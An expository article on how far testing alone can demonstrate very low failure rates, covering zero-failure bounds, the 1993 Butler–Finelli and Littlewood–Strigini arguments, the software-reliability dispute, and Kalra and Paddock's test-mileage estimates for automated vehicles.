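# Demonstrating very low failure rates through testing alone

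## Failure-rate targets and what a clean test run shows

Anyone who builds an aircraft or a nuclear reactor has to decide how often it may fail dangerously, then show that it fails no more often than that. Running the system for a long time and counting the failures can show this for modest requirements, but not for the strictest ones. Civil aviation, for example, tolerates a catastrophic failure about once in a billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour), and no test of practical length can confirm a rate that low. Engineers and regulators have argued for decades about what other evidence could fill the gap.

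### How engineers state a target

A failure-rate target is the highest frequency of a defined failure that a requirement allows. The unit depends on the system's job. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. A protection system acts only when something else goes wrong, so its target is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when a dangerous condition requires it to. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England had a target of 10⁻³ per demand, according to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. For road vehicles, the natural unit is the mile. For a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions that is learned in training, usually as a neural network), the unit is often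 the episode, one run of the task from start to finish. The requirement may be a cost budget, which caps the expected total of some safety cost per episode.

The unit used for a failure-rate target matters. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. They also mention an American air traffic control system that was allowed no more than three seconds of downtime a year, and note that many short outages could be worse than a few long ones with the same total downtime.

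A failure-rate target can look far more severe when it is converted from a probability per mission to a probability per input. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli describe a flight computer that reads its inputs ten times a second and is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The program processes 360,000 inputs during the mission, so its allowed failure probability on each one is only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

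A required reliability is ultra-high if no feasible amount of failure-free testing could confirm it. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, apply the term to failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour and call rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ moderate. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is 100 times lower than that threshold, and the 10⁻¹² per hour that Littlewood and Strigini cite for a processor on urban trains is 100,000 times lower.

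### Whether software has a failure rate at all

Hardware fails physically when it wears out or breaks, or when something like an electromagnetic field disturbs it. Spare copies are a good defence against these failures, because two healthy components seldom break at the same moment. A design fault is a mistake in the specification, design or code. It is present in every copy from the first day, so three identical computers with the same bug will all produce the same wrong answer. Software has only design faults, but hardware can have them too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that replacing software with hardware is usually no solution, since an equally complicated circuit offers as many chances to get the design wrong.

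This leads some engineers to say that a program is either right or wrong, and so cannot have a failure rate. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) put a program's reliability at either 1 or 0, and think it is a mistake to treat software like the other components in a reliability calculation. Butler and Finelli accept the premise that a program is either correct or incorrect when measured against its specification.

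A deterministic program can still fail at random times, because the inputs that trigger its faults arrive unpredictably. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on one input in a million. The same input will trigger the fault every time, but in an aircraft, when that input next occurs depends on weather, traffic and what the pilot does. If ten inputs arrive each second, drawn at random from normal use, the program will fail about every 28 hours on average, at unpredictable times. Littlewood traces the belief that such failures aren't random to the engineering term "systematic failure". A fault does systematically cause a failure whenever the right circumstances occur, but those circumstances arise as randomly as anything in hardware.

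A program's failure rate depends on both the program and its operational profile, which is how often it meets different inputs and conditions in real use. A change in the profile changes the rate, even if the code stays the same. Littlewood gives the example of an operating system that runs well at one site and badly at another.

### Why anyone asks for 10⁻⁹

A target of one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) is less extreme than it sounds, because the public is exposed to the whole fleet and not just one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini cite D. R. Miller's calculation that with 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour leaves a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure occurs somewhere in the fleet.

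The sum implies roughly 100 million flying hours, or a little over nine hours a day for each aircraft. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of catastrophic failures from this system across the fleet is 0.1. At 10⁻⁸ it would be one, and at 10⁻⁷ it would be ten. An aircraft also carries many critical systems, and ten of them, each exactly meeting the 10⁻⁹ target, would bring the expected number back up to one. Seen this way, the target is fairly ordinary, and the difficulty is entirely in showing that a system meets it.

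### The zero-failure bound

The best result a test can give is that nothing failed. Let *p* be the probability of failure on each trial. The chance of getting through one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The tester picks a confidence level *C*, say 95%, and asks how large *p* could be before a clean run became less likely than 1 − *C*:

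(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*n* ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

Since −ln(0.05) is 3.0 and −ln(0.01) is 4.6, the tester needs about 3/*p* clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most *p*, and about 4.6/*p* for 99% confidence. Conversely, *n* clean trials give a zero-failure bound of 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. For a system that runs continuously, the tester counts hours instead of trials and uses the same multipliers.

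| Target (per trial or per hour) | Clean trials or hours, 95% confidence | Clean trials or hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The targets in the first rows can be demonstrated with patience and a good simulator, but the target in the last row would take one machine about 340,000 years of continuous running.

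Published versions of this table can differ by a factor of ten. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts continuously operating safety functions into bands, and the strictest band covers 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. For that band, Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists 300 million clean hours at 95% confidence. The standard's annex, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists 3 billion. Both figures use the same multiplier, but Ladkin's is based on the lenient end of the band and the annex's on the strict end.

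### When something does fail

The claim can still be demonstrated if a failure occurs during the test, but the test must run longer. If the tester allows *k* failures, the multiplier becomes *m*, the expected number of failures at which *k* or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. With no failures allowed, e⁻ᵐ = 0.05, which gives the familiar 3.0. With one allowed, e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*) = 0.05, which gives 4.74, and with two the multiplier is 6.30. The tables in the American military standard *MIL-STD-690D* follow the same progression. Qualifying a part at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour with 95% confidence takes 299,375 hours with no failures, 474,375 with one and 629,375 with two.

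Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, consider a reactor protection system with a target failure rate of 10⁻³ per demand at 99% confidence. A clean test needs 4,603 demands, and one failure raises the total to 6,636. With nine failures, the most in their table, the test would need nearly 18,800 demands, so the observed failure rate would still be only about half the target.

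In practice, no regulator would license a reactor system with a known bug, whatever the statistics. The supplier must fix the fault and then establish how much of the earlier testing still counts. Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as new and starting from zero, because a bad repair can do unlimited damage and the earlier record contains no information about it. Littlewood and Wright noticed that repeating the original test can be too lenient, because it ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes. A failure on the first demand is grounds for suspicion, and their rule, which counts the earlier results, would then require 6,634 further demands without failure. After a failure on the 4,602nd demand, it would require only 2,033. Repeating the original test also allows a supplier to keep trying until the system passes, since one with a true failure probability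 of exactly 10⁻³ passes about one time in a hundred. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their own rule makes no allowance for a repair that introduces a new fault.

### The rate and the confidence in it

Each of these results contains two numbers, a reliability that describes the product and a confidence level that describes the strength of the evidence. In guidance from the standards body ASTM, "R99C90 at 2,000 hours" means that testing has demonstrated, with 90% confidence, that 99% of units survive 2,000 hours. More testing at the same reliability target raises the confidence but does not change the product.

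A test report's "99% confident that the rate is below 10⁻³" tends to become "the rate is 10⁻³" by the time it reaches the risk assessment. Littlewood and Wright call this dangerously misleading. The remaining 1% covers every value from 0.001 up to 1, and the bound doesn't show where in that range the true rate would lie. In the worst case, the system would fail on every demand, and the average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, would be about 0.011, eleven times the claimed rate.

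A failure-free test run is weak evidence that a system will keep running without failure for much longer. Suppose an observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches a system run for *t*₀ hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini show that, under one standard way of representing this ignorance, the probability that the system survives a further *t* hours is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). It therefore has an even chance of surviving a further *t*₀ hours, and a one in eleven chance of surviving a further 10*t*₀ hours. After a thousand failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another million is about one in a thousand.

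### What the calculation takes for granted

All of this depends on the expression (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is correct only if the tests resemble real use, the trials are independent, the system stays the same throughout and somebody notices every failure. Daniels and Tudor think these conditions so rarely hold for software that the whole method is flawed. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that several of the objections describe misuse of the method, and that it works for systems with modest targets. Neither side believes testing can demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹.

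Matching real use is probably the hardest condition to meet. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing with randomly generated cases that have the same probabilities as in actual use. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run without failure for 35,040 hours, enough for a 95% bound of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and then crash the next day. Littlewood and Strigini call such a test a textbook mistake, because the date affects the program and the test therefore has to sample the dates on which people will use it. This is statistically correct, but it assumes that the testers know what the program depends on, and they may not. Ladkin describes software whose developers had deliberately avoided any use of satellite positioning.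 When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Runs are not independent if a program keeps data from one run that affects the next. Another of Daniels and Tudor's examples is a counter that works 65,535 times, then wraps round to zero and gives a wrong answer. Those clean runs would support an upper bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability of failure per run, yet the next run is certain to fail. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, recommends defining a trial by a known starting state, a triggering input and a definite outcome, and resetting the memory between trials. This suits reactor protection systems rather well, since real demands on them may come a year apart. It suits operating systems badly, because a single trial would have to include everything from switching on to switching off, and Ladkin doubts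 that any such sequence of inputs would ever occur twice.

The condition that nothing changes is hard to meet. The bound applies to one version of the software on one kind of hardware, so an update restarts the count of test hours unless someone can justify carrying the old hours over. Hours are also not always interchangeable. A million copies running for one hour each add up to a million hours, but as Daniels and Tudor observe, they provide no evidence that any copy would survive a second hour.

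Finally, the bound depends on the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether each output was right: a person, a second program, or a set of checks. If the oracle catches only a fraction *d* of failures, a run with no reported failures limits *d* × *p* rather than *p*, so the bound on *p* grows from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*). An oracle that misses half the failures doubles the testing needed for the same claim. One that cannot detect a particular kind of failure gives no bound on that kind, however long the run. Careful checking also takes time, and Butler and Finelli remark that a test often takes much longer than the program itself needs to run when the tester has to work out whether each answer was correct.

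## Statistical theory of testing for one failure in a billion hours

In two 1993 papers, researchers extended this arithmetic into a general argument that no feasible test can confirm ultra-high reliability in complex software. Butler and Finelli used classical statistics, which treats the failure rate as a fixed but unknown number. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which represents an observer's beliefs about the rate as a probability distribution, updated as test results come in. Ladkin and Littlewood call both papers canonical in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015).

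### Waiting for a failure

Butler and Finelli start from life testing, the traditional way to measure the reliability of hardware. The tester runs *n* copies of a system under realistic conditions, replaces any copy that fails, and stops after *r* failures. If one copy fails every μ hours on average, *n* copies together produce a failure every μ/*n* hours, so the expected length of the test is

*D* = μ × *r* / *n*

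Their example is a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. At a constant failure rate, that implies an average time to failure of 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) hours, which is almost exactly 10¹⁰. The expected wait for a single failure is then:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
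| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli think a test programme could rarely afford more than ten of them.

The target here is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, because the 10⁻⁹ has to cover the whole mission. But the table understates the testing needed, because a single failure is poor evidence about the rate. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a good system, with an average time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, from a bad one that fails ten times as often. The time to first failure varies widely, and a good system has a 5% chance of failing within the first 513 million hours. A tester who is willing to reject only 5% of good systems therefore has to accept any system that lasts longer than that, and the bad system will do so more than half the time. To reduce that risk to about 1%, the tester has to wait for three failures,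 which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

All of this assumes that the chance of failure on each input stays the same throughout the mission. If it varied, the tester would have to estimate it separately for each stage, and Butler and Finelli point out that this would take even more testing.

### The exception for slow systems

There is one kind of system for which Butler and Finelli think a tester could measure ultra-high reliability. Suppose a system receives *K* inputs per hour and each input takes *R* hours to test. In a mission of *t* hours it handles *Kt* inputs, so if the mission's failure probability is *P*, the failure probability on each input is about *P*/(*Kt*). The tester should expect to run *Kt*/*P* inputs before seeing a failure, and this takes

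*D* = *R* × *K* × *t* / *P*

A system with rare inputs has fewer chances to fail, so each input can have a larger share of the permitted risk. The tester can also skip the idle time between inputs. With the same target as before and 0.1 seconds per test, the expected time to a failure drops steeply as inputs become rarer:

| Inputs in real use | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
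| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

If the system receives one input a day in operation, the tester needs about 417 million inputs. Establishing the bound with 95% confidence would take three times as many inputs, all without failure. One machine could run them in about four years, so the project is practical.

Flight control does not qualify, because it handles ten or more inputs a second and the tester can do little to slow it down. Butler and Finelli also doubt that most slow systems would do as well as the table suggests. Engineers tend to use all the computing power they have, so a program with more time between inputs usually spends longer on each one. If *R* grows in proportion to 1/*K*, *RK* stays constant and the expected test again takes 1.14 million years, however rare the inputs are.

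Computers have become much faster since 1993, which makes the exception more useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test of a control algorithm already in service. The test ran and checked 320 cases per second on each core of ordinary hardware. At that speed, one core would need about four hours to run the 4.61 million failure-free tests required to claim, with 99% confidence, a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ per test. On a 32-core machine, the expected test time for Butler and Finelli's once-a-day system would drop from 1.32 years to about eleven hours.

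The test oracle took most of that time. Without it, each core could run the program about a million times a second, and 32 cores could get through the 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs for one expected flight-control failure in a little over four months. Computers are therefore fast enough to run a test of that size on a small program. But nobody would be checking the outputs, and the inputs would not be independent trials. A flight computer stores information from earlier inputs, and its commands move the aircraft, which changes the inputs that follow. A realistic test therefore has to run through whole flights. Ashmore treats real-time software separately. He calculates that a claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which he thinks stretches plausibility.

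Hardware engineers can also shorten a test by making the conditions harsher than normal, since a part that survives a heavy load should survive a light one. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this doesn't carry over to software. The method relies on knowing what counts as stress and on behaviour changing smoothly as the stress increases. Software typically fails on a specific, unobvious combination of events instead. Both 1993 papers also rejected two other shortcuts, extrapolating from a record of bug fixes and running several separately written versions of a program.

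### The Bayesian version

Life testing shows how long a tester must wait, but an airline or regulator wants to know how likely the system is to survive its next million hours. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian method because it gives that probability directly, but it requires the observer to state beliefs about the failure rate before the test begins.

They represent these beliefs with a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers with two adjustable parameters, *a* and *b*. If λ is the failure rate per hour, the density is

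*p*(λ) = *b*ᵃ λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−*b*λ) / Γ(*a*)

where Γ(*a*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. The average rate is *a*/*b*. The gamma distribution is convenient because test results change only the parameters. After *x* failures in *t*₀ hours, the observer's beliefs are again a gamma distribution, with *a* + *x* in place of *a* and *b* + *t*₀ in place of *b*. So *a* works like a number of failures already seen, and *b* like a number of hours already spent on test. A clean run leaves *a* as it was and adds *t*₀ to *b*.

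If the observer knew the rate λ exactly, the probability of surviving another *t* hours would be exp(−λ*t*). Averaging this over the updated beliefs gives

*R*(*t*) = ((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ

To represent an observer with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini give every possible failure rate equal weight, which amounts to setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Values of *a* and *b* close to zero might also seem to represent ignorance, but they work only if the test produces some failures. If it produces none, the updated density becomes proportional to 1/λ, the area under the curve is infinite, and it gives no usable prediction. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the formula reduces to *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which gives an even chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours without failure. An observer who starts from ignorance and wants a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours must therefore first observe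 10⁹ hours without a failure.

They admit that this observer is unrealistic, since people usually know something about how a program was built. But they find that classical and Bayesian answers generally agree within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

### How strong the prior belief has to be

To see how strong, Littlewood and Strigini take a system that needs a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours, meaning an even chance of surviving that long. It has just completed 10³ hours without failure. The observer can conclude that it meets the requirement only if *a* and *b* satisfy

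((*b* + 10³) / (*b* + 10³ + 10⁶))ᵃ = 1/2

One solution is *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837.2. Before the test, an observer with those beliefs would have given the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. Another solution is *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 332,333, which gives a 49.9% chance before the test. The thousand failure-free hours raised the probability by about four percentage points in the first case and about a tenth of a point in the second.

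The test adds so little because systems of very different quality are all likely to pass it. A system that fails every 100 hours on average has only about one chance in 22,000 of running for 1,000 hours without failing, so a clean run is excellent evidence against a failure rate that high. But a system that fails every 100,000 hours passes 99% of the time, and one that fails every million hours passes 99.9% of the time, so a pass barely helps distinguish between them.

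This doesn't depend on the gamma distribution. By the rules of probability, the chance of surviving a further million hours after a clean test equals the prior chance of surviving both the test and the million hours, divided by the prior chance of surviving the test. The observer who began at 45.8% had given the system about a 92% chance of passing, so a pass could raise that belief only by a factor of 1/0.92, to 50%.

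Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after a thousand-hour test must have believed in it before the test. This is true if the observer expected the system to pass, but slightly too strong in general. With *a* = 0.1003 and *b* = 1, the observer gives the system an even chance of passing the test and a 25% chance of surviving a million hours. A clean test doubles the 25% to 50%. But a one-in-four chance that an untested program will run for 114 years without failing is still an optimistic starting point, which the observer needs other evidence to justify.

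### Whether to use probabilities for software

Butler and Finelli saw two options, and liked neither: relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or stop trying to confirm it by experiment. Aviation regulators had already taken the second. They relied on DO-178B, guidance from the industry body RTCA on developing and checking airborne software. RTCA set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's summary, the regulators wanted a very low failure probability, could not get proof of it, and so adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification".

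Engineers who deny that software has a failure rate think that estimating one wastes money and tempts people to delude themselves. They would rather have better development practices without the figures. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that this leaves no good way to choose between practices, because calling one set of practices better means claiming that it makes accidents less probable. If the calculation shows little reason to be confident in a 10⁻⁹ claim for a new flight-control system, they consider that a benefit of the method, since people deciding whether to accept the risk ought to know it.

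The argument resumed in March 2015, after Ladkin and Littlewood drafted a replacement for the statistical annex of IEC 61508. The draft required future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as those in the past record, and illustrated why with software that has a hidden maintenance mode. If the old users never entered that mode but the new application occasionally triggers it, the software will fail there despite its perfect record.

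The dispute took place on a mailing list for safety engineers, under the heading *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. Littlewood (2015) repeated an argument he had first written down thirty years earlier, that failures are random because the inputs are random. Tudor (2015) answered that a messy world does not make the software's execution random. He thought the idea of software reliability was costing industry and taxpayers money and holding back Britain's nuclear sector, and he wanted it removed from the standard.

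By that evening the two were much closer to agreement. Tudor accepted that the environment was almost certainly random and objected only to the claim that software has a reliability of its own. Littlewood suggested speaking of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair". This wording does not affect the 1993 arguments, because their formulas use only the rate at which failures occur in operation.

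Ashmore argues that an estimate of the software's failure rate is worth having, using a fault tree, a diagram for calculating how component failures combine into a system failure. In his example, the system fails if part C fails, or if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail. The failure rates are 10⁻⁵ for C and 10⁻² for the backup. Engineers commonly enter an implausibly low rate for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C appear to cause almost all system failures. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, and the two failures are independent, the software and its backup contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as C. An engineer who trusted the first calculation would spend money improving the wrong part. An estimate good to within a factor of ten would be enough to prevent this.

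### The defence of existing certification

Other engineers accept Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 argument but conclude that, since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, RTCA was right to certify software without asking for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that the absence of a better method doesn't make good practice sufficient. They would prefer regulators to admit that confidence is limited and then choose openly. A regulator could keep the system out of service, or could set a less strict requirement for its early years and defend that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

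Littlewood and Strigini also think that certification standards are wrong about what good practice shows. Careful development and review are meant to prevent or remove faults. When they succeed, the program is more likely to contain no faults at all, but this does not show that a program with faults will fail less than once in a billion hours. They therefore want assessors to treat good practice as evidence for a probability of perfection. They complain that the industry has collected remarkably little data on how well its practices work. Nobody records, for example, how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false.

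Daniels and Tudor defended certification again in 2022, this time citing a service record. They count about 27,000 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor. They report that in that time no passenger flight has ended in the loss of the aircraft because software developed under these standards failed to meet its requirements. Their count excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe.

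Littlewood and Strigini answered that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, but an incomplete one. Daniels and Tudor would also have to show that most of these systems really achieved 10⁻⁹, that following DO-178B was the reason, and how likely the next aircraft type is to do as well. For the last step, the 1993 paper gives a formula in which an observer who started from ignorance and has seen a method succeed *n* times out of *n* should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After twenty successful aircraft types, there would still be about a 1 in 22 chance that the next one misses its target. This is far too high for a catastrophic risk, although evidence from testing and operation could reduce it.

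Everyone in this dispute accepts that airliners are safe. In his 2015 post, Littlewood estimated that critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had demonstrated about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. A new design needs to be at least as reliable on its first day in service, and he thought this was probably impossible to show in advance. He had heard a regulator advise against flying on a new aircraft type until it had completed a few million failure-free hours. Three million failure-free hours would give a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is a thousand times the target of 10⁻⁹.

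### No fixed limit

The 1993 papers are sometimes cited as proof of a fixed limit on what testing can show. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) describes a "hard mathematical limit" of about one failure in 100,000 hours that no better testing method could overcome. He advises developers to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any such limit, though they had often seen figures of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand attributed to them, even by people who agreed with them. Their 1993 paper does mention 10⁻⁴, but as the lowest failure probability that British nuclear guidelines allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software. They had aimed to show how much failure-free operation is needed to support a claim at a chosen level of confidence, so that readers could judge whether the test was feasible.

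Littlewood and Strigini call it absurd to apply one limit to every system, since systems range from a reactor protection function of a few lines of code to a national air traffic control network. The required test times support their view. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. That is 34 years on one machine but only about four months on a hundred, and a developer with a cheap product could easily test a hundred.

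Since 1993, faster computers have extended what testing can demonstrate, but they have also made other doubts more important. Littlewood and Strigini single out doubts about the test equipment and the oracle. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle cannot recognise the failure in question, passing more tests will never bring that chance below 1%.

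## The estimate that automated vehicles need billions of test miles

People often say that self-driving cars would need billions of miles of testing. Yet cars ought to be easier to test than airliners, because people tolerate far more deaths on the road. About one person dies in a crash for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. At 25 miles per hour, that is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 270 times the rate of catastrophic failure that aviation allows. It falls just outside the range that Butler and Finelli call ultra-high reliability.

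The estimate comes from Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Driving to safety*, they asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, or safer. At the time, Google's 55 automated vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009 and had been in 11 crashes, none fatal.

The estimate uses American figures for 2013 as benchmarks, when 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. The rates per 100 million miles were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. To convert miles into years, the estimate assumes 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which adds up to 21.9 million miles a year.

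### A floor of 275 million miles

The simplest of the three questions is how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human-driven cars. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as an independent trial, so this is the zero-failure calculation again. For 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and 95% confidence, it gives 275 million miles, which would take the 100 cars 12.5 years. The distance would be 422 million miles at 99% confidence and 64 million at 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components.

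*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves that 1/*p* samples are too few to tell reliably between a car that crashes with probability *p* and one that never crashes. After that many trials, the first car still has a 37% chance of having had no crashes. At the rate of deaths from human driving, 1/*p* is 92 million miles.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it is enough only if nobody dies during the test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet 20% safer would have a 9% chance. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) points out that even a car that works perfectly cannot avoid every collision. If perfect driving prevented half of all road deaths, a fleet of such cars would still have only a 22% chance of completing the test without a death.

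A stricter target can raise even this floor to billions of kilometres. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) starts from a German estimate of one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. It allows the car's perception system between a twentieth and a thousandth of that rate, because perception is only one source of risk and automated cars should be safer than human drivers. Even at a twentieth, the floor is 15 billion kilometres.

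### Where the billions come from

Kalra and Paddock get their billions from two harder questions. One is how far the cars would have to drive for someone to measure their death rate to within 20%. If *x* people die during the test, chance typically moves that count up or down by about √*x*, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√*x* as a fraction of the count. To bring the margin down to δ, the tester needs

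*x* = (1.96 / δ)² deaths, which takes *n* = *x* / λ miles

where λ is the fleet's true death rate per mile. For δ = 0.2, that is 96 deaths. At the human rate it would take 8.8 billion miles to observe them, or 400 years for the 100 cars. Measuring the rate to within 5% would take 1,537 deaths and 141 billion miles.

The safer the cars are, the more miles it takes to measure their death rate, because deaths are rarer. A fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive 44 billion miles to measure its rate to within 20%. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the cars may only need to know that they are safer than human drivers.

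That is the last of the three questions. The tester provisionally assumes that the fleet is no safer than human drivers, and abandons the assumption only if there are surprisingly few deaths. There are two possible mistakes. A fleet that is no safer might pass by luck, and 95% confidence limits that risk to 5%. A fleet that really is safer might fail by bad luck, and the test's power is the probability that this doesn't happen. If *H* is the human death rate and the fleet's true rate λ is lower by a fraction *A*, so that λ = (1 − *A*)*H*, the required distance is

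*n* = λ × ((1.645 + *z*) / (*H* − λ))²

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level, and *z* depends on the power: 0 for 50% and 0.842 for 80%. For a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, the required distance is 5 billion miles at 50% power and 11.3 billion at 80%. The 5-billion-mile figure is a poor basis for planning, because half of all fleets that really were 20% safer would fail the test.

The distance is so long because the two expected death tolls are close together. Over 11.3 billion miles, about 124 people would die at the human rate and 99 at the safer fleet's rate, and chance typically shifts either total by ten or eleven. For a fleet only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the 100 cars, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

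For injuries and crashes, the same formulas give millions of miles instead of billions:

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur (95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20%, for a fleet at the human rate (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
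| Rate below the human rate, for a fleet 20% better (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

### Fleets that are much safer than human drivers

Developers hope for much more than a 20% improvement, and a larger improvement should be easier to detect. Kalra and Paddock's chart covers improvements of up to 90%, but their formula fails well before 90%. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, it gives 177 million miles at 80% power. This cannot be right, because it is about 100 million miles below their own minimum. Even 177 million miles without a death would not be convincing, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would do as well 14% of the time.

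The formula relies on the normal approximation, which treats the number of deaths as if it followed a bell curve. Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only when the expected number of failures is above 30. At 80% power, the expected number drops below 30 once the improvement exceeds about 31%, and for the fleet that is 80% safer it is 0.4. With no deaths at all, the approximation puts the upper limit on the death rate at zero, so a single mile without a death would count as proof that a car is safer than a human driver.

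The remedy is to calculate the probabilities directly from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses exact intervals of this kind to plan tests with 80% power, and warns that approximate ones need care if they are to stay on the safe side. The tester first decides how many deaths to allow. The multipliers are the same as for any test that permits some failures: 3.00 for no deaths, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two. Dividing each by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives the distance. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers:

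- If the test allows no deaths, it takes 275 million miles and the fleet passes 55% of the time.
- If it allows one death, it takes 435 million miles and the fleet passes 75% of the time.
- If it allows two deaths, it takes 578 million miles and the fleet passes 87% of the time.

Reaching 80% power therefore takes about 580 million miles, more than three times what the formula gives. The 100 cars would need 26 years. The same method gives these distances for other improvements:

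| Fleet's true improvement | Kalra and Paddock's formula | Exact Poisson test | Deaths allowed in the exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.3 billion miles | about 13 billion | about 120 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion. Kalra and Paddock wrote that no improvement between 5% and 90% would be practical to demonstrate with 100 cars, but their formula implies that demonstrating a 90% improvement would take only a little over three years. Under the exact test, it would take 20 years. Demonstrating an improvement of 80% or 90% would still take hundreds of millions of miles, not billions. The "billions" apply to demonstrating smaller improvements or measuring the death rate precisely.

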